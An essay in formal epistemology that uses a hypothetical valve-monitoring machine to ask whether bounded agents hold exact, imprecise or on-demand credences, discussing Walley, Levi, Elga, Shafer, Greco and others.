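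Someone might have good reason to fall short of Bayes' rule when changing beliefs carries a penalty, as it did for Machine A, which answered 0.75 instead of 0.9. In 2020, Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman proposed that people learn from experience how to make inferences quickly, but have limited capacity for doing so, and therefore concentrate on whichever source of information has usually mattered most. On this account, people give too little weight to background rates if the evidence has usually been more informative, and react too little to new evidence if the background rates have been. Two people could therefore agree about how common a disease is and how reliable its test is, yet give different answers after the same positive result, because they learned to make such judgments in different environments.

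## Would it be better to say that the belief is indeterminate or absent?

Perhaps a finite agent has exact credences in some events and only a range of credences in each of the rest. Philosophers call a credence of the second kind imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mainly discusses a version of this view in which a set of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. The functions all assign the same probability to an event if the agent's credence in it is exact, and they assign different probabilities if it is imprecise.

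### From two credences to a range

Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.6 in an event *A* and 0.7 in an event *B*, and nothing in its memory bears on how the two are related. As in Pollock's example, the laws of probability then require the probability of "*A* and *B*" to be between 0.3 and 0.6. It can't exceed 0.6, because *A* happens whenever both do. The probability that *A* doesn't happen is 0.4 and the probability that *B* doesn't is 0.3, so the probability that at least one doesn't happen is at most 0.7, and the probability that both happen is at least 0.3.

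De Finetti proved that whenever an agent's credences in a list of events are coherent, the credences it could coherently give one more event form an interval, which may be a single point. The agent may choose any number in the interval, but each choice restricts the later ones. For example, if it chooses 0.42 for "*A* and *B*", it must give 0.88 to "*A* or *B*".

Peter Walley's natural extension, from *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), reaches the same limits through prices. Suppose the machine will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if *A* happens, and 70 cents for one on *B*. If it buys both, it gains 70 cents if both events happen, loses 30 cents if only one does, and loses $1.30 if neither does. A ticket on "*A* and *B*" for 30 cents gives the same results, except that it loses only 30 cents if neither event happens. So a machine that would buy the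 first two tickets should buy this one too. Similarly, if it would sell the ticket on *A* for 60 cents, it should sell the ticket on "*A* and *B*" for 60 cents, because that ticket never pays more than the one on *A*. Its prices don't commit it to buying or selling the ticket on "*A* and *B*" at any price between 30 and 60 cents.

Natural extension also works if the machine starts with ranges. If the probability of *A* is between 0.5 and 0.6 and that of *B* is between 0.7 and 0.8, then the probability of "*A* and *B*" is between 0.2 and 0.6. The machine only has to store the bounds that define the set of probability functions, not the whole set.

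### How much do the ranges tell the agent?

Suppose the valve machine has a credence of 0.01 in the failure of each of its 100 valves and no view about whether they fail independently. Its credences then allow any probability from 0 to 0.01 for "valves 3 and 41 both fail", but any probability from 0 to 1 for "an even number of valves fail". If exactly one valve fails every day, with each equally likely to fail, the number of failures is always odd. If all the valves fail together on one day in a hundred and none fails on other days, the number is always even. Both cases are consistent with the machine's credences.

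If each valve instead fails with probability ½, the machine's credences allow nearly every event to have any probability from 0 to 1. Two outcomes are opposites if each valve works in exactly one of them. Giving probability ½ to each of two opposite outcomes fits the machine's credences, so an event that contains both could have probability 1, and an event that contains neither could have probability 0. There are 2^99 pairs of opposites, and a randomly chosen event almost certainly contains both outcomes of some pairs and neither outcome of others.

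A range can still be enough to act on. Kyburg, in *Full Belief*, considers an agent that never faces stakes more lopsided than 99 to 1. If its credence in a claim is above 0.99, it can never expect to gain by betting against the claim, so it behaves as if it were certain. The machine's range for "valves 3 and 41 don't both fail" is 0.99 to 1, so at these stakes it can safely act as if they won't both fail, even though it has no exact credence. By contrast, its range for an even number of failures doesn't help it decide on any bet that it could either win or lose.

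Very wide ranges also obstruct learning. Suppose the machine is estimating whether a batch of valves is faulty, and an alarm is nine times as likely if the batch is faulty than if it isn't. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.5 to 0.99 after one alarm and 0.9 to nearly 1 after two. But a range from 0 to 1 stays the same after any number of alarms, because conditionalization never changes a credence of 0 or 1, and each credence between them is the updated value of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Walley's reply that we shouldn't expect much from complete ignorance, which is a trivial state, but that a state close to it can lead to reasonable conclusions.

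Computing a range can be as hard as computing an exact answer. Suppose the machine has no credences about the simple sentences in a long formula. The highest probability that coherence allows for the formula is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 0 otherwise, so finding this end point means solving the satisfiability problem. The machine could instead compute a wider range that is certain to contain the correct one, but the width would depend partly on how long the machine ran.

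Another objection is that the end points are themselves exact. If the evidence doesn't justify a credence of 0.42, it is hard to see how it could justify a range from exactly 0.3 to exactly 0.6. We could replace each end point with a range, but those ranges would have end points too. The encyclopedia's pragmatic answer is that every model of belief simplifies, and we should make ours only as complicated as we need. We have a better answer for the valve machine, because its end points follow from exact numbers in its memory. This answer usually doesn't work for a person who says their credence is "somewhere between a third and a half".

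### An unknown number or no number

Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, complains that Bayesians often confuse an exact credence that nobody has managed to measure with a credence that isn't exact. Suppose a machine's choices between bets on valve 7 and bets on coin tosses show only that its credence lies between 0.0195 and 0.0205. If the machine's memory contains the number 0.02, and this number guides its choices, it has an exact credence that we have measured roughly. If nothing in the machine favours one number in the range over another, its credence is indeterminate, and a better measurement would find nothing more. (Levi reserves the word "imprecise" for the unmeasured case, but most writers now use it for both.)

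*The Measurement of Belief* discusses ways of measuring belief that give only inexact results, unlike the methods of Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, which give unique probabilities. We can't tell from an inexact measurement which of Levi's two cases we are looking at. We also can't give an agent an incentive to reveal its range in the way we would for an exact credence. In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no numerical scoring rule for imprecise credences is strictly proper, meaning that none guarantees that an honest report is the agent's only best report.

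But the difference can show up in choices. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg that Levi discusses, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but also prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No exact credence in black explains both preferences. Preferring red to black requires a credence in black below ⅓, which makes "red or yellow" more probable than "black or yellow". So if people have an exact credence that they can't identify, at least one of these choices is a mistake. If their credence in black is indeterminate between 0 and ⅔, Levi considers both choices permissible, because each is the better bet for some credence in that range.

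In the hardest cases, a bounded agent has the information it needs but can't work out what follows from it, so its belief is not indeterminate in Levi's sense, where a range of probabilities represents missing information. If the valve machine's simulations of the pipes place the implied probability between 0.60 and 0.62, its model still implies a single probability, and the range describes what the machine has found out about it. For a claim about a distant digit of π, de Finetti's theorem allows only 0 or 1, so an agent that took its ranges from the theorem would still have to be logically omniscient.

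Levi says that limits on memory and computation make it hard to meet any standard of rationality, so they are no special objection to exact credences. He thinks even superhuman agents should sometimes have indeterminate credences, because their evidence is too thin. In 2012, Miriam Schoenfield argued instead that evidence always supports an exact credence, but that agents with limited computing power needn't have one. According to the encyclopedia, her argument shows only that complexity is sometimes the source of indeterminacy, so thin evidence could be another. On Schoenfield's view, the valve machine may have a range of credences when it can't compute the number for the pipes. But we would still need to find out whether it has a range or an exact credence that it can't access.

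### Two bets that guarantee five dollars

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that ranges give bad guidance when an agent makes several choices in a row. Suppose an agent cares only about money, and its credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Someone tells it that they will offer it two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
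- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. An agent with an exact credence will accept at least one of them, because bet A is worth taking at any credence below 0.6 and bet B at any credence above 0.4. But for the agent with a range, each bet is worth taking at some credences in its range but not at others. Many theories of imprecise credence therefore allow it to refuse each bet, so it can end up with nothing when it could have had $5 for certain.

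Elga considers several ways of preventing this and rejects them all. The agent could bet as if its credence were the midpoint of the range, 0.45. But it would then value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, and ranges were supposed to avoid such exactness. Or its range could narrow when it acts, so that refusing bet A leaves it with 0.6 to 0.8 and it then accepts bet B. But then putting on a rain poncho should also make you more confident that it will rain. Or the agent could refuse bet A and plan to accept bet B. Elga objects that bet B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered bet A first, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently. He concludes that perfectly rational agents have exact credences.

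According to the encyclopedia, Jake Chandler, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out a rule for imprecise credences that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires across a series of choices. They defend rules that merely permit an agent to refuse both bets, and object that the stricter rule gives counterintuitive results in other cases.

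Elga sets computational limits aside, and says his argument is no objection to some of the theories he criticises if we take them as advice for agents that aren't ideal. But even a bounded machine can notice the guaranteed $5 gain by adding up two short lists of payoffs, so lack of time doesn't excuse missing it. If there were a thousand bets on long formulas, missing such a gain would be as excusable as missing an incoherence in a long list of credences.

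Narrowing a range without new evidence is also less strange for a machine that is short of time. If its range for the pipes is 0.5 to 0.7 because it has simulated only a few days, it can narrow the range by simulating more. If it has no time for that, it could use 0.6 for all of the day's bets. It would then accept at least one of any pair like Elga's. The figure is somewhat arbitrary, but the machine can treat it as a rule for acting instead of a conclusion about the pipes.

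So Elga's bets and exact end points are only minor problems for the range view when an agent lacks time rather than evidence. The width of the ranges and the time needed to compute them are more serious, because narrowing a uselessly wide range often takes computation that the agent has no time for.

### No credence until someone asks

Perhaps the agent doesn't have even a range until a question comes up. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct their probabilities and preferences, and also the small worlds in which they make these judgments. On this view, an expected-utility analysis is an argument by analogy, which compares the decision with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. An engineer who says there is a 0.7 probability that water will reach the town is in effect comparing her evidence with what a gambler knows about a ticket that wins seven times in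 ten. The comparison may or may not be convincing, and sometimes another kind of argument is better. But if Shafer is right, she had no credence to report until she made the comparison.

On the constructive view, choices also need not reveal a belief that was already there. Shafer (1981) noted that critics of his theory of evidence objected that it lacked a betting interpretation like the one that gives Bayesian credences their meaning. If people construct a degree of belief by weighing evidence, it needn't match any price they were already disposed to pay for a bet. *In defense of a constructive, information-based approach to decision theory* (1997) similarly argues that agents generally aren't given preferences or probabilities in advance and have to generate them from the information relevant to their situation.

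Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, point out that real problems don't come with a set of states and a set of consequences. In their theory, agents choose between simple programs, such as "if the pressure is low, close valve 5, and otherwise do nothing". If an agent's preferences among such programs satisfy certain axioms, an observer can find states, consequences and probabilities that fit them, even if the agent has never thought in those terms.

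Psychologists have found much evidence that people construct preferences. Carenini and Poole, in *Constructed Preferences and Value-focused Thinking*, refer to a large number of studies that support this view of decision making, and Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, stresses that people's preferences depend on how someone elicits them. In a well-known experiment from 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked 173 people to choose between bets like these:

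- a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1
- a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2

The experimenters also asked participants to price each bet. Of the 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

This result is about preferences and is only limited evidence about credences. The experimenters stated all the chances, so people could agree on the probabilities and still reverse their preferences. The result does create a problem for anyone who wants to infer credences from preferences, since choices and prices may imply different credences. The closest evidence about belief itself is that people's estimates change when a question lists examples of the event.

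### First select, then reason

In *Humility and Complexity*, Greco (2025) models an agent that constructs its credences in two stages. It first selects a few possibilities that seem relevant, which form a small world, and then reasons about them using probabilities and expected utilities. Greco agrees with Harman that a finite mind can't keep a vast body of credences up to date, but argues that switching to all-or-nothing beliefs doesn't remove the difficulty.

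His main illustration comes from Daniel Dennett. A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery without realising that this will also bring out the bomb, which is on the same wagon. Its designers then build a robot that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third robot that is meant to ignore irrelevant consequences, but it is still listing the consequences to ignore when the bomb explodes. None of these robots uses probabilities. They fail because they can't pick out the questions that matter.

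Once an agent has selected a small world, reasoning within it can be easy. With 20 valves there are about a million outcomes, and a machine that checks a billion outcomes a second can check them all in a millisecond. But the machine first has to choose the right 20 valves out of 100, so much of the difficulty is now in the selection. Greco calls this stage a black box and admits that nobody has a good account of how it works.

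It is unclear what an agent believes about possibilities that the model leaves out. A poker player thinks about which of the 52 ordinary cards an opponent may be holding, but not about whether the opponent has an "earl of quills". Greco argues that leaving out this possibility amounts to giving it probability 0, because the probabilities in the model must add up to 1. This is true of the model, but I doubt that it describes the player. A player with credence 0 should be willing to bet any sum against the earl of quills, and no evidence should change the player's mind. But if someone offered such a bet, the player would wonder why, and if the card turned up, the player would rethink the whole situation. Greco himself thinks that open-mindedness consists largely in being ready to replace one's small world in this way. It seems more accurate to say that the player had no credence about the earl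 of quills than that the player had a credence of 0. The player did act as if there were no such card, which at ordinary stakes may count as full belief in Kyburg's sense, but such a belief doesn't require an exact credence.

### Do different answers show that there was no belief?

If the wording of a question affects which small world an agent selects, it can also affect the answer. The agent may still construct its answer from attitudes it already had, so this effect does not show that it had no belief before the question. Kim (2012), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge*, also holds that agents construct the beliefs they deliberate with case by case, but distinguishes these beliefs from a stable set of background attitudes.

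We can test this by asking the agent about an event in two different wordings, then changing what it knows and asking again. Suppose the valve machine answers 0.61 when asked whether water will reach the town, and 0.45 when asked whether the town will be cut off, because the second wording makes it simulate too many broken valves. The second answer implies a probability of 0.55 that water will arrive. Engineers then record that they have replaced an old valve with a better one, and the answers change to 0.71 and 0.35. The probability that water will arrive has risen by 0.10 under both wordings, so both answers seem to depend on the same information about the valves. The machine had that information before anyone asked, so it would be misleading to say that it had no view about the town's water, although its answers don't show whether that view corresponds to 0.61, 0.55 or some other number.

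If the answer to the second question had stayed at 0.45 whatever the engineers recorded, it would have been evidence only of how the machine responds to that wording. A person who says "50 per cent" to every unfamiliar question may be doing something similar. An agent whose answers vary may therefore have a belief that it reports badly, or no belief at all, so we have to look at what makes the answers change.

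### Actions without beliefs

The blog post *Some issues with Bayesian epistemology* takes the most sceptical view, that there is no need for beliefs in addition to internal states and actions. It adds that programs can efficiently compute answers on demand while following Bayes' rule only for fairly limited classes of problems. So a machine that works out its answers on demand will often contradict itself. This isn't a problem for a sceptic, because if the machine has no beliefs, its answers don't show that its beliefs are inconsistent.

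But beliefs are useful for explaining and predicting what agents do. Suppose the valve machine stores a failure probability of 0.02 for valve 7 and 0.01 for valve 8. It orders more spare parts for valve 7, sends mechanics to check it more often, and pays more for a ticket that pays out if it fails. Someone could predict all of this knowing only what the machine is for and that it considers valve 7 more likely to fail. They could also predict that the machine will adjust its orders, inspections and prices together when it learns that valve 7 is new. A full description of the machine's internal states would support the same predictions, but it would be far longer and would not apply to another machine that does the same job with a different program.

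The encyclopedia quotes James Joyce's objection to theories that rely on behaviour alone. We can't tell when an agent's behaviour reveals what it wants without knowing something about its state of mind. The valve machine might close valve 5 because it expects a leak or because of a short circuit. This objection doesn't refute the blog post, which allows for internal states. But the number 0.02 is such a state, and it guides the machine's decisions, inferences and answers. On a functionalist view, a degree of belief is whatever plays that role, so the number is a belief even if we don't call it one.

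The sceptic has a better case when no internal state plays this role. An example is the machine that prices every bet on an even number of failures at 50 cents on the dollar because it can't evaluate such bets. If we credited it with a credence of 0.5 in this event, we would expect the price to change when the machine learned more about the valves. But if it learns that each valve fails with probability 0.005 instead of 0.01, the probability of an even number of failures rises from 0.57 to 0.68 by its own model, and the machine still offers 50 cents.
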